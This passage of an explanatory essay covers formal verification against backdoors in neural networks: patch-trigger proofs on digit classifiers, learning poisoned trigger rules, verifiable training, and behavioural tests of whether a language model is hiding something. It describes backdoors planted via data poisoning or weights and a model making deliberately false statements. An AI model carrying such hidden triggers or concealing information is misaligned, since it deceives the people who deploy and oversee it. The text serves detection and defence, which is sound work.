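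Programs written in good faith can fail this kind of proof too. A simple checker that only tracks where data goes would reject the condition `amount + 0 * len(name) <= 4 * income`, although the name has no effect on the result.

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) looked for a small patch that makes an image network give the same wrong label to many pictures. They considered 3 × 3 pixel patches on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, where a patch can go in 676 places. For each place, their method lets the nine pixels take any values and uses a relaxation to check whether one choice of values could produce the target label on every picture in a set. If the relaxation rules this out at all 676 places, no such patch exists for that set.

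The method was tested on 51 honestly trained networks, with 100 pictures for each network and each of the ten digits as the target. In 455 of the 510 cases, it proved that no patch worked on all the relevant pictures. The other 55 failed proofs could be due to real triggers or to a loose relaxation.

Real triggers rarely work on every picture, so Pham and Sun also developed a statistical version. If a patch works on at least 90% of pictures, it works on all five pictures in a random set at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The method draws many such sets and tries to prove for each one that no patch works on all five. If it succeeds often enough, a patch that works on at least 90% of pictures is very unlikely to exist. For one network and target digit, reaching that conclusion took 95 sets.

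Both versions assume that the trigger is the same patch in the same place on every picture. They don't cover triggers that change with the picture, the type that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Pham and Sun expect those to be much harder to rule out, because the proof would have to include local robustness as a special case.

### Evidence that does bear on concealment

A counterexample can suggest intent if its structure is unlikely to arise by accident. A single misread digit is ordinary, but one small patch that makes a network read thousands of different digits as a 2 is more suspicious. A line of code that compares the applicant's name with "Ada Quill" is hard to explain innocently. However, Pham and Sun found two patches that worked at least 80% of the time on a network trained without a backdoor. An examiner therefore needs to know how often similar patterns appear in such networks.

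Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that inputs that triggered a backdoor, which examiners may have after an attack, can be enough to work out the trigger rule if the attacker installed it only by changing labels in the training data. The attacker's training method learned the rule from labelled examples, so an examiner with as many examples can learn it by running the same method. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models agreed with this. The theorem doesn't help an examiner who has never seen the trigger, and it doesn't cover attackers who tamper directly with the weights or the random numbers.

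Records of how someone built a program may reveal more than the finished program does. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would block the backdoors they describe for networks whose weights the buyer can see, even though nobody could detect those backdoors afterwards. The company would have to do considerably more work than in ordinary training, and the proof doesn't help a buyer who relies on the company to design the procedure.

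A claim that a language model itself is hiding something should be tested with experiments on its behaviour. One experiment, based on the formal definition, is to change the situation so that a false statement no longer helps the model reach its apparent goal, and see whether the model still makes it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention and shows how to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. The paper acknowledges that attributing intent to AI is contentious. The experimenter also has to show that the model has the correct information and uses it elsewhere, which is difficult because the model may be playing a role and its beliefs may change with the prompt.

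### Refusing to deploy without a proof

A buyer can reject a program because it lacks a proof without believing that anyone is hiding something. Suppose the loan classifier would save the bank $1 million, but would cost it $50 million if small changes to an application could flip the decision. With the earlier figures, the chance of this is 10.1%, so the expected loss is about $5 million. The bank should reject the classifier, even though the chance of a backdoor is only 0.1%.

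If the verifier never succeeds on such classifiers (f = 1), its failure doesn't change either probability. The bank should have refused deployment before the attempt, and it should still refuse. Only a successful proof could have changed the decision. A rule of "no proof, no deployment" therefore puts the burden of proof on the builder without implying that the builder did anything wrong.

Even when honest builders supply a proof 99% of the time, about ten of every eleven builders who fail to supply one are honest. A 9% chance of a backdoor is a good reason to inspect the program and ask for the training records, but accusing the builder of fraud requires much stronger evidence.
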